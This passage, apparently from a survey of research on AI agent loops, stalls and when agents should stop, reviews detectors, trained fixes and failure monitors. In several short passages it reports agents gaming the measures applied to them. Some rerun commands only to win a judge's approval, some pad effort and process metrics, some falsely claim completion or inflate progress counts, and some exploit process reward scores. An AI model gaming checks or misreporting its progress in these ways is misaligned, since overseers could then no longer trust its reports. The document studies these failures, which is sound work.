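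Agents can also repeat a cycle of actions, such as reading a file, running the tests, reading the file and running the tests again (A-B-A-B). A rule that looks for four identical steps in a row misses this. OpenDev's window catches it at the fifth call, when A appears for the third time, but misses a cycle of ten or more different calls, because none of them appears three times among the latest 20. Chen and colleagues' detector catches a cycle of any length as soon as one call returns the same result as before. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cyclic pattern itself.

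Exact matching misses repeated calls when the agent words the same request differently. He and colleagues therefore also flag very similar calls, such as near-identical searches. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent is repeating earlier steps "without justification". The model compares candidate stretches of the trajectory in pairs, so 10 stretches need 45 comparisons and 20 need 190. This loop check took about 85 seconds, the longest of the paper's ten checks for different kinds of failure.

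### Which detector fires where

The invented trace below shows how these rules differ. It assumes that the tests always give the same result on the same code, that nobody else edits the files, and that the agent remembers what it has read. "Call count" flags three identical calls within 20, "exact match" flags a step with the same call and observation as an earlier one, and "four in a row" is the OpenHands rule. The detectors don't interrupt the run. A similarity check would also flag most of the exact repeats, so the table lists it only where it adds information.

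| Step | Action | Observation | New information? | Detectors that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the settings file | Contents | Yes | |
| 2 | Run the tests | 3 failures | Yes | |
| 3 | Read the settings file | Same contents | No | Exact match |
| 4 | Run the tests | Same 3 failures | No | Exact match, cycle |
| 5 | Edit the parser | Saved | Not a probe | |
| 6 | Run the tests | Same 3 failures | Yes | Exact match, call count |
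| 7 | Check the build | Running | Yes | |
| 8 | Check the build 10 minutes later | Running | Yes | Exact match |
| 9 | Check the build 10 minutes later | Finished | Yes | Call count |
| 10 | Search the code for "timeout" | No matches | Yes | |
| 11 | Run the same search with another tool | No matches | No | Similarity |
| 12 | Open notes.txt | Not found | Yes | |
| 13 | Open notes.txt | Not found | No | Exact match |
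| 14 | Open notes.txt | Not found | No | Exact match, call count |
| 15 | Open notes.txt | Not found | No | Exact match, call count, four in a row |

Six of the probes are useless. Exact match flags seven probes, five of which are useless, so its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is 71% and its recall (the share of useless probes that it finds) is 83%. The call count has a precision of 50% and a recall of 33%. The four-in-a-row rule makes no false alarms but finds only one of the six useless probes. It may be suitable for stopping a whole run, since a false alarm would end useful work, but a rule that only collects statistics can be more sensitive.

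The similarity check gives the right result for step 11, but a search for "time-out" would be just as similar to step 10 and might find the error message. Whether a reworded probe is redundant depends on what it could find.

### Repeats that are worth making

An exact repeat of a reliable probe has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero if nothing has changed since the last one. In the trace, however, the agent edits the code before rerunning the tests at step 6, so when it gets the same three failures, it learns that its edit didn't fix them.

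The same applies to polling, which means checking repeatedly on something that changes by itself. Suppose a running build has a 10% chance of finishing in any given minute, and the agent has just checked and seen "running". If it checks again one second later, the EIG about whether the build has finished is only 0.02 bits. After a minute it is 0.47 bits, and after ten minutes it is 0.93 bits, because the chance that the build has finished by then is 65%. If the second check also returns "running", the observation is the same as the first, but the agent has learned that the build is taking longer than it probably expected. A detector that compares only calls and observations treats the one-second check and the ten-minute check alike.

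An agent may also have good reason to rerun a flaky test, or may need to repeat a probe because it no longer has the result. OpenDev, for instance, saves space by replacing a file's text in the agent's history with a note of its length, and the agent can recover the text by reading the file again.

Detectors handle such cases with exemptions. He and colleagues exempt test runs that check a change, commands whose output varies over time, and deliberate batch processing. Their system scores how repetitive the steps look before applying the exemptions, so the evidence of repetition stays on record. Without the exemptions, its duplicate-step detector produces more false alarms. OpenDev instead lets the user allow a flagged call once, after which the check becomes active again.

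An exemption can be simple to implement if the system tracks what has changed. For example, it could count test runs separately for each version of the code, which would exempt step 6 while still flagging step 4. For polling, it could set a minimum interval between checks. Neither exemption shows that the agent had a good reason for the repeat, and some agents rerun commands only to get a judge's approval.

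### How often detectors agree with people

He and colleagues compared their detectors with human judgments on 200 runs of coding agents. Of these, 100 came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, 60 from a benchmark of terminal tasks, and 40 from one of Android tasks. Two annotators independently marked the defects in each run, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators judged whether each repeat made sense in context, so rerunning a test after a relevant edit did not count as a defect.

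| Defect | Precision | Recall | Annotators' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate step | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Dead step | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Cyclic or repeated tool calls | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

About 86% of the runs that the detector flags for duplicate steps contain them, according to the annotators, and the detector misses about 15% of the runs that do. Cycles were harder to identify for both the detector and the annotators. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the 200 runs they cover include 80 that He and colleagues used to tune the detectors' thresholds. The annotators recorded whether each run contained a defect, so the figures don't show how accurately a detector identifies individual steps.

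To find dead steps, whose output influences nothing later, He and colleagues check the record for signs of influence, such as a result that appears in a later message or tool call, or that affects a file or a decision. This takes much less work than replaying the run but is less reliable, because an agent can quote a result that it didn't use or use one without mentioning it. Even so, of the 11 defects, dead steps and runs that kept growing without consolidating their progress had the two strongest associations with task failure.

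### Finding endless loops before an agent runs

Some loops come from the program around the model, so it's possible to find them by reading the code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, present IAL-Scan, which analyses an agent's source code without running it. An ordinary code analyser would miss many of these loops because agent frameworks pass control between models and tools through settings and registered functions. IAL-Scan translates eight frameworks into a common form and then works in four steps:

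1. It draws a graph of how model calls, tool calls and stored messages can lead to one another.
2. It finds the cycles in the graph and keeps those that can repeat a costly call or make the stored history grow.
3. It discards ordinary program loops, such as those that fetch successive pages of results.
4. It checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a timeout, covers each remaining cycle. A limit on an inner loop does not count if an outer loop can keep restarting it.

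Hou and colleagues found an example in an NVIDIA virtual assistant. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one makes the message history longer.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 public agent projects. A language model filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68, spread across 47 projects. Most of the frameworks offer step caps or similar limits, but developers had left them out, switched them off or put them where they didn't cover the cycle. The six false alarms all had limits that were hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default setting.

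The 68 cases are places where a loop could run without end, not necessarily places where one has. The scan also missed at least seven cases, which Hou and colleagues confirmed among the loops reported by two simpler methods. The language model's filtering varies between passes, and it kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases when run twice more on the same candidates. IAL-Scan deliberately excludes runs that stall for reasons that don't show in the code, including those in which the agent keeps trying something new.

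### Why agents repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues studied loops mainly on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, received the location (3, 0), and later repeated the search twice with the same result. The search would keep returning that location until the agent marked the server as visited, which it eventually did.

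Loops became more common when the agent's history was shortened to fit the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the system summarised older messages after the history passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Larger models showed the same effect. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger summarising, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with summaries.

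To test whether missing records cause the repeats, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in runs of Qwen3-8B where the agent was about to choose its next action. They made two versions of the history at each point, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled eight next actions from each. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and in 48.8% when it was missing. Since the two histories were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the record prevents immediate repeats.

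The record also helps the agent distinguish useless repeats from useful ones. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where trying again was reasonable because an earlier repeat of the call had returned something new. With the record, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 16.5% of samples at the looping points and 51.7% at the others. Without it, the rates were much closer, at 53.3% and 64.8%.

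However, keeping records doesn't solve the whole problem. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that had been summarised. Chen and colleagues describe every loop as adding no new information. That is true of the full trajectory, but in the second group of runs the agent may have been recovering a result that its summary had lost. Even when summaries explicitly listed the actions already taken, 52.0% to 62.7% of runs had loops, so the agent often failed to use a record it had.

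### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models working with summaries, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. For Qwen3-8B the rates were 85% and 68%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they were 48% and 12%.

Loops waste calls from a limited budget, so they could cause some of these failures. But hard tasks can make both loops and failure more likely, and longer runs have more chances to include a repeat. Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this second explanation. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in tasks with an exact loop as in tasks without one. In tasks where a repeated call returned something new, the odds were 2.00 times as high. If wasted calls were the main cause of failure, the informative repeats should have had the weaker association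 with failure.

Near-duplicates, which are calls that change only small details or get the same result with different arguments, had the opposite association with failure. With the full history, they appeared in 76% of tasks, and the odds of failure in those tasks were 0.68 times the odds in other tasks. Summarising the history raised the share of exact loops from 6.6% to 24.8% of actions, while the share of near-duplicates fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore count only exact repeats as loops. A detector that treated every similar call as waste would have flagged nearly half of the agent's actions, many of them in runs that succeeded.

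### Interrupting a loop

After detecting a loop, the system can warn the agent, block the call or end the run. In the genetics pipeline, Guo and colleagues tell the model to stop using tools and write its final report. This instruction stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the 200-call cap. Of the 12 stages where the loop stopped, eight succeeded and four failed.

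Chen and colleagues had less success with a reminder on CodeGym. Qwen3-8B looped in 58.7% of runs with the reminder and 57.3% without it. Ending the run when a detector fired lowered the success rate from 25.1% to 21.7%. The results may differ because the models were stuck in different kinds of loop. The genetics model often repeated calls because it didn't recognise that it had finished, so telling it to finish was the right correction. An agent stuck in the middle of a CodeGym task needs to find a different action, which the reminder doesn't suggest.

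Blocking duplicate calls also left the agent's choices unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The success rate was 25.3%, and the agent used slightly more text per task because it still had to write out every call the blocker refused. An evaluator who counted only the calls that ran would find loops in 5.7% of tasks and might conclude that the agent had stopped repeating itself. A blocker also acts before there is a new result, so it can return an outdated answer if the world has changed.

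### Training on the agent's own loops

DeLoop, the method the paper is named after, trains the agent to avoid loops. The researchers collect runs and use the exact-match rule to flag every looping action. They pair each one with the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. In the server task, the looping action is the repeated search and the preferred action is marking the server as visited. They then use direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, to make the preferred action more likely relative to the looping one when the model is shown the history from just before the loop.

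Chen and colleagues trained each model on pairs from its own runs. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and it can use failed runs, which supplied 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B. The table shows results on 300 new tasks with summaries at 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Runs with loops, before → after | Success, before → after | Steps per task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
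| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

The small models succeeded about as often as before in roughly a third as many steps, and the two larger ones succeeded more often. The trained Qwen3-14B ran through the tasks only once, so its success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

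Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but this explains only part of the improvement. Among runs of Qwen3-8B that lasted 6 to 10 steps, the share with loops fell from 33.2% to 13.1%. When Chen and colleagues trained for as long on pairs of randomly chosen actions from the same kind of runs, loops did not decrease, so the improvement depends on identifying the loops.

Training also reduced useful repeats, though by less. Looping actions fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of Qwen3-8B's steps, while repeats that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%. The results were weaker outside CodeGym. A version trained on pairs from several environments looped less in all four of the other environments in the main comparison. But in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, it still looped in 83.5% of runs, and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

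Chen and colleagues also examined what the trained model does instead of looping. They stopped runs at 250 points where the original agent had looped and let each model choose one action. After training, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It chose the action that had originally broken the loop about as often as before, at 19.2% compared with 20.8%. The largest change was in how often it submitted a final answer, which rose from 3.6% to 24.0% of cases, so in many cases the model had learned to finish rather than to find a more informative probe.

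Finishing early is sensible if further steps would not have helped, and the steady success rate suggests this was often true for Qwen3-8B. With a learning rate almost four times as high, only 0.7% of runs contained a loop, but the agent stopped too early, taking an average of 1.6 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

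## How early can a stall be recognised, and when should an agent stop looking?

Loop detectors look for repeated actions, so they can miss a long stall in which the agent's actions all differ but neither its belief about the target nor the state of the task advances. Stalls are hard to recognise because a sensible search also includes fruitless stretches. Whether the agent should have stopped depends on what another probe was worth at the time.

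### When to give up a search

The basic stopping rule is to continue as long as another probe is expected to add more value than it uses up. Suppose an agent is looking for a document that exists with probability 0.5. If it exists, each search finds it with probability 0.4, regardless of earlier results. Finding it adds 10 units of value, and each search uses up 1.

The first search succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it is worth 2.0. If it fails, the probability that the document exists falls to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, by Bayes' rule, and the next search is worth 1.5.

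| Failed searches so far | Probability that the document exists | Value of the next search | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 37.5% | 1.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 26.5% | 1.06 | Yes |
| 3 | 17.8% | 0.71 | No |

A rational agent stops after three failed searches. This plan gains 1.44 on average after costs, even though it finds nothing 61% of the time. In 11% of cases, the agent gives up on a document that exists. Three failed searches were therefore not a fault. They weren't a stall either, because each one changed the agent's belief.

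The right number of searches depends on how much the document is worth. If it were worth 100, the agent should stop after eight failed searches, so no fixed limit suits both cases. The right number also depends on why searches fail. If 0.4 is the chance that the agent's wording matches the document at all, repeating a failed search with the same wording won't help.

In this example, the agent can decide whether to stop by considering only the next search. Each failure lowers the value of searching again, so once a search is not worth doing, no later search will be.

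The one-step rule stops too soon when one probe makes later probes more valuable. Suppose the agent can also read a glossary, which reduces its gain by 1 but gives the document's exact title. With the title, a single search is certain to find the document if it exists. Reading the glossary and then searching gains 5 − 2 = 3 on average, about twice as much as the three ordinary searches. But the glossary, like each of the exclusive-or settings, has no value on its own, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never reads it.

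### Teaching a model when it knows enough

In most tasks nobody supplies these probabilities, so an agent has to learn when to stop. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, define the goal as choosing the step t that maximises the expected value of

γᵗ · r(x, yₜ)

Here r measures how good the answer yₜ to problem x would be if the agent stopped at step t. The discount γ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later answers and so replaces a penalty for each probe. With γ = 0.95, an agent with a 60% chance of a correct answer should ask another question only if it expects the reply to raise that chance above about 63%.

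The main experiment used medical diagnosis. GPT-4o simulated conversations between doctors and patients for 1,233 diagnosis problems, and Llama-3.1-8B attempted a diagnosis from the conversation up to each point. This gave a success rate for stopping there. Liu, Qu and colleagues then built pairs of training examples:

1. They found a question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "terminate".
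2. They replaced only this last exchange with another one that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled the altered version "continue".
3. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision.

The conversations in a pair have the same number of exchanges, so a model trained on them can't use length to decide when to stop. With ordinary fine-tuning, the small model Qwen2.5-3B had learned to stop more often as conversations grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. On 200 dermatology problems unlike the training data, that version did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions, while the version trained with CaRT did better, though its advantage was smaller than on familiar problems.

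In a separate test on 102 original and altered conversations, training on pairs raised the share of correct stopping decisions from 57% to 85%. Adding the explanations lowered that share to 66%, although they had improved the choice of stopping points in full conversations. The evidence therefore supports using the pairs more strongly than adding the explanations.

CaRT's medical training examples all come from conversations that included a decisive answer. Its measure of optimal stopping also excludes conversations in which no answer sharply raised the success rate. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise when it has enough information, but it did not test whether an agent whose searches have all failed can judge if the information will ever come.

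### Stalls in which every action differs

An outside system can detect a stall by tracking what the agent believes. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "belief trapping" for an agent that keeps acting without making meaningful progress toward its goal. Its system, PoS, makes the agent maintain a written belief covering the current state of the world, the questions still open and the changes still to make. The same language model checks each update for contradictions and missing evidence.

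PoS then calculates a health score over the last eight updates:

Health = 1 − P · max(S, R)

P is the share of questions open at the start of the window that stay open throughout it. PoS calculates the same share for the changes still to be made and uses the higher of the two. S is the share of updates without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the belief returns to an earlier state. PoS reports trapping when health is 0.25 or lower.

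Suppose an agent starts the window with four open questions and no other unfinished work, and seven of the eight updates bring no progress. If all four questions stay open and the belief never returns to an earlier state, health is 1 − (1 × 0.875), or about 0.13, and PoS raises an alarm for trapping. If the agent settles one question, P falls to 0.75 and health rises to 0.34, so there is no alarm. An unfinished question alone does not trigger an alarm, because health stays high if the agent keeps making progress on it.

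In diagnosis tasks, an update counts as progress if half the sum of all changes in confidence exceeds 0.30. No failed search in the document example changes the belief that much, so PoS would report trapping after eight failures, whatever the document was worth. A rational agent would stop after three failures if the document was worth 10 and after twelve if it was worth 1,000. The alarm would therefore come five searches too late in the first case and four too early in the second. The health score measures whether the belief is changing, but it doesn't include the payoffs and costs that determine when to stop.

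PoS distinguishes three patterns of trapping. The agent's belief may stay still, cycle through earlier states, or "drift", meaning it changes without advancing the question the agent is working on. Drift made up 56% of the trapping on RCA-100, a set of 103 software faults to diagnose. Detectors that look for exact repeats can miss drift because the agent may do something different at every step.

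When PoS diagnoses trapping, it also gives the agent guidance on what kind of action to avoid and what to find out or change. Removing both the diagnosis and this guidance lowered accuracy on RCA-100 by 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the full system used about five times as many tokens per task as an agent that simply kept its full history, although most of those tokens went into maintaining and checking beliefs.

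A trapped run can still succeed. On RCA-100, PoS reported trapping in 74% of runs with Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3, but Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate (51% versus 50%).

### Measuring progress by milestones

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for stalls by tracking which of a task's milestones have been reached. Before a run, a language model writes several plans for the task, and the system keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the valid plans. It arranges them in a graph that shows which must come before others. The "ready frontier" is the set of unreached milestones whose prerequisites are complete. If the agent goes 16 observations without progress on this frontier, DynSTEER reports "frontier stagnation" and stops the run. It also stops runs for dangerous actions and for low scores on a stage of the task.

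In one run, the agent had to find the oldest text message that matched a request. It clarified the request and obtained the current time, but then made no progress towards retrieving the message. DynSTEER would have stopped it after 22 of its 29 batches of actions.

Shi and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs, so no agent was interrupted. All the rules together would have saved 17.7% of the steps on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, and 8.4% on a sample of only 39 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Frontier stagnation accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the saving on ToolSandbox and 4.9 on SWE-bench Pro.

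A milestone rule can mistake useful investigation for a stall. An agent that rules out one module after another may be close to finding a bug, yet reach no milestone until it fixes the bug. The graph can also be wrong, so an agent that sensibly skips an unnecessary milestone may look stuck. In DynSTEER's graphs, 84% of the tool operations were correct when compared with graphs made by experts.

### Conflicting evidence on early warning

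Stopping a run saves the most when the warning comes near the beginning, and two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether such an early warning is possible. Both use AUROC, the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, report early warning of many failures. They tested three models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. TRACER gives each step a risk score based on the strongest of four signals:

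- the model found its own words improbable
- the agent's message closely resembled one of its recent messages
- a tool's result did not fit the request
- the user's reply did not fit the agent's message

TRACER's score for a whole run depends on the run's riskiest steps. Its AUROC for complete runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, higher than for any of the four alternatives. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm within the first 20% of the run in 68.0% of failed airline tasks, 97.3% of failed retail tasks and 97.4% of failed telephone tasks.

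In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found early signals nearly useless. Five open models answered difficult research questions by searching the web, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Averaged across models and benchmarks, final confidence had an AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither confidence nor any of four measures based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and combining the measures did not help.

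Li and colleagues attribute this to "path switching", in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador gave its early searches a confidence of 65–70%, but it soon abandoned them, changing direction twice before it found the right person.

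Confidence became more informative after the last switch, even among tasks of similar difficulty. But steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when the agent knows more anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching. And nobody can know which switch is the last until the run ends.

### Tasks, signals or metrics?

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switched paths less often. Halfway through these runs, the AUROC of confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78. For GLM-4.7 it was 0.72, compared with intermediate values of 0.56 to 0.62 on the research tasks. The model and the signal were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks. Customer service also involves actions with lasting effects, such as changing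 a booking, which may make early signals more useful there.

The choice of signal also matters. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and judge the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. The table compares the AUROC of this external monitor with that of the agent's own confidence.

| Progress through the run | External monitor | Agent's confidence |
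|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 |

The monitor was better until the agent finished, which suggests that the trajectory contains early signs of failure that the agent's confidence does not reflect. TRACER also uses patterns in the trajectory, such as repetition. Still, an AUROC of 0.680 means the monitor would rank a successful run as riskier than a failed one about a third of the time. This was a single experiment with one agent and one benchmark.

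The wording of the confidence question could also have weakened the signal, because the agent in the main experiment estimated whether its next step would find valuable information, not whether the run would succeed. But when Li and colleagues asked one model for its chance of reaching the correct final answer, the signal was still weak early on and rose sharply at the end.

The disagreement may come mainly from the metric. TRACER's early-warning rates cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often it raised an alarm in successful ones. A detector that flagged every run at its first step would get 100%. For complete retail runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER had an AUROC of 0.673. At that AUROC, flagging 97.3% of failures means also flagging at least 31% of successes, and a score computed from only the first fifth of a run would probably do worse.

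The signals in *Last Step Matters* do just as well on this metric. An alarm that sounds whenever confidence is below 90% halfway through the run catches 96% of failures. But only 64% of the runs it flags fail, compared with 62% of all runs. These averages imply that it also flags nearly nine out of ten successful runs. TRACER may well be better, but the early-warning rates alone can't show that.

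Both studies also measure progress as a share of the finished run's length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. A practical test would set the alarm at a fixed number of steps and report how many successful runs it flagged.

### Agents that stop too soon

Agents also end runs themselves, sometimes with most of the work undone. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. A task's size was the amount of text exchanged with tools in a successful reference run. The smallest tasks took up to 64,000 tokens and the largest about a million. The limit on an agent's tool calls was the total number in the reference run, plus half the number that run had used for business operations.

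As tasks grew from the smallest size to the largest, the average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Among runs that ended with an unsuccessful final answer, the share that had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their allowed tool calls left rose from 2.4% to 54.0%.

This benchmark gave no credit for unused calls, so stopping early made sense only if an agent had little chance of completing the remaining work. Other results suggest that persistence often helped. On the largest tasks, agents that had failed a check on a goal recovered within seven further checks 73.0% of the time, averaged over tasks. Agents in the runs that ended early might have recovered less often if they had continued.

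A strict limit on tool calls would also have cut off many runs that later succeeded. *SkillHorizon* examined 3,374 runs in which a business action had failed by the time the agent had made as many calls as the reference run. If these runs had ended there, 13.6% would have succeeded on the smallest tasks and 5.3% on the largest. With the extra calls, 70.8% and 27.4% did.

### The cost of stopping the wrong run

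Letting a bad run continue wastes the cost of its remaining steps, while stopping a good run loses the value of its result. Suppose that a flagged run fails with probability q, that success is worth V, and that finishing costs c. If there is no other way to do the task, the run should stop only when

(1 − q) · V < c

The confidence alarm from *Last Step Matters* is right 64% of the time halfway through a run (q = 0.64). If success is worth 10, continuing after an alarm has an expected value of 3.6, so stopping is worthwhile only if the resources needed to finish the run are worth more than that. If the alarm were right 95% of the time, the threshold would be 0.5.

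Restarting the runs that the mid-run alarm flags doesn't make the alarm useful. A flagged run still has a 36% chance of success with only half its steps left, while a fresh run succeeds 38% of the time on average but needs all of its steps. Restarting would therefore roughly double the steps needed to reach the next answer, for almost the same chance that it is right.

After the agent has finished, the same alarm is much more useful. If it flags runs with final confidence below 90%, 88% of flagged runs are failures, and it catches 76% of all failures. Li and colleagues compared two published methods that use confidence. One makes the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence drops during a run. The other checks confidence only after the final answer and, if it is low, restarts the run and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps,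 restarting was more accurate for both models tested on all three benchmarks. The methods also give the agent different instructions, so timing may not be the only reason.

Counting only saved steps overlooks runs that would have succeeded if they hadn't been stopped. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to set a reminder. It called the wrong tool with badly formed arguments and found the right one after several retries. The benchmark gave the complete run a perfect score of 1.0, but DynSTEER scored one stage at 0.272, below its limit of 0.40, which triggered its stopping rule. DynSTEER's savings include every step after a stop, even if those steps would have completed the task.

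If an alarm is false, redirecting the agent does less harm than stopping it. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, Kimi-K3 was investigating slow requests to an inventory service and could not tell whether the database or the service was causing the delay. PoS detected trapping at step 22 and prompted the agent to look for evidence that would distinguish the two. Three more actions brought little progress. The agent then found that processor activity had risen during the incident, which pointed to the service, and it submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27. Ending the run at the first alarm would have made it a failure.

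## Which process metrics can rise while nothing is found out?

An agent can make a lot of visible effort without finding anything out, so rewarding effort may not fix agents that abandon long tasks early. A process metric is a score based on how an agent works, such as the steps it takes or the sources it reads, and not on the result. Padding is activity that raises a process metric, or looks like work, without helping the task.

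Martha Feldman and James March (1981), in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, described human organisations that gather information without using it, collect more after they have already decided, and ask for new reports while ignoring the ones they have. They argued that gathering information shows other people that a decision-maker is careful and competent. Information can therefore benefit whoever collects it even when it has no value for the decision. An agent comes under similar pressure when training or an evaluator rewards it for looking thorough.

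### What raises each metric

| Process metric | Activity that raises it without informing anyone | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | Rerunning a reliable test on unchanged code | Compare each call and result with earlier ones |
| Tokens written | Restating the plan at every step | See whether longer runs give better answers |
| Sources read | Opening pages that repeat one another | Remove sources and replay the run |
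| Evidence coverage | Opening every relevant item without relying on any | Alter an item's contents and replay the run |
| Checklist items | Ticking "verify the fix" after a test that would pass anyway | Run the same test on the unfixed code |
| A judge's approval | Describing a useless change persuasively | Measure the result outside the transcript |
| The agent's progress report | Writing "improved" or "90% done" | Compare the report with the state of the task |

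Suppose two agents look for a bug that is equally likely to be in any of eight modules. The first runs three reliable tests, each of which rules out half of the remaining modules, and gains 3 bits of information in three steps. The second reads only the opening lines of all eight modules, checks that the program starts, and writes a long summary. It learns nothing about where the bug is, but scores higher on steps, tokens, sources read and coverage. The grounding metric in *DataTrace* also measures coverage, so it too can rise when an agent learns nothing.

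More computation doesn't reliably produce more understanding either. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gave agents up to ten batches of test flights, with 200 drones in all, to work out which hidden causes determine whether a drone survives. Larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently help. The best of 30 models designed drones that survived 68.0% of the time, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes, and explanation scores stayed near zero even in winning runs. Agents therefore sometimes reached a good design by trial and error, without learning why it worked.

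In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. A checklist of engineering tasks would have shown every item complete. The study covered only two cases, though a second model and agent framework failed in the same ways.

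### Counting the same item twice

Even a count of results can mislead if it includes repeats. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect 10, 25, 50 or 100 distinct items from code repositories, such as files that match a description. A program checked each submission against a hidden list. In the basic set-up, GPT-4.1-mini's number of submissions kept rising, but 88% of them were duplicates. The model found an average of 6.4 valid items per task and completed one task in 36.

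Fewer duplicates did not guarantee success, as GPT-5.4 submitted duplicates only 11% of the time in the same set-up but completed 31% of the tasks. Cai and colleagues then added a controller that stored what the agent had submitted, filtered out repeats, moved repeated searches on to new pages and prevented the agent from finishing early. With this controller, three models completed 69–78% of tasks. The duplicate rate fell to zero because the controller removed the duplicates, so that figure doesn't show that the models stopped producing them.

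For GPT-4.1 running in LangGraph, a common agent framework, refusing to let the agent finish early raised success by only 8 percentage points by itself, with a 95% interval from −3 to 22. The full controller raised it by 42 points.

The evidence on inflated counts is thinner. Cai and colleagues define "progress inflation" as reporting more valid items than the checker accepted, and they describe runs where this happened but give no overall rate. In a second set of tasks, where agents checked and repaired small pieces of data, they found false claims of completion in two of 24 combinations of model and set-up, at a rate of 17% of runs in each. Agents failed much more often by running out of steps or stopping early without claiming to have finished.

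Asking agents to keep a checklist of accepted items, duplicates and the number remaining did not help them complete more tasks. With or without the checklist, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items and three of nine with a target of 100. At 100 items, Claude Code submitted about 13 more duplicates per task with the checklist, and Codex about nine fewer.

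### Rewards for steps

Padding becomes more likely when developers train a model on a process metric. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so training can reward good reasoning before the final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which language models learned to exploit these scores on mathematics problems. The models often added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

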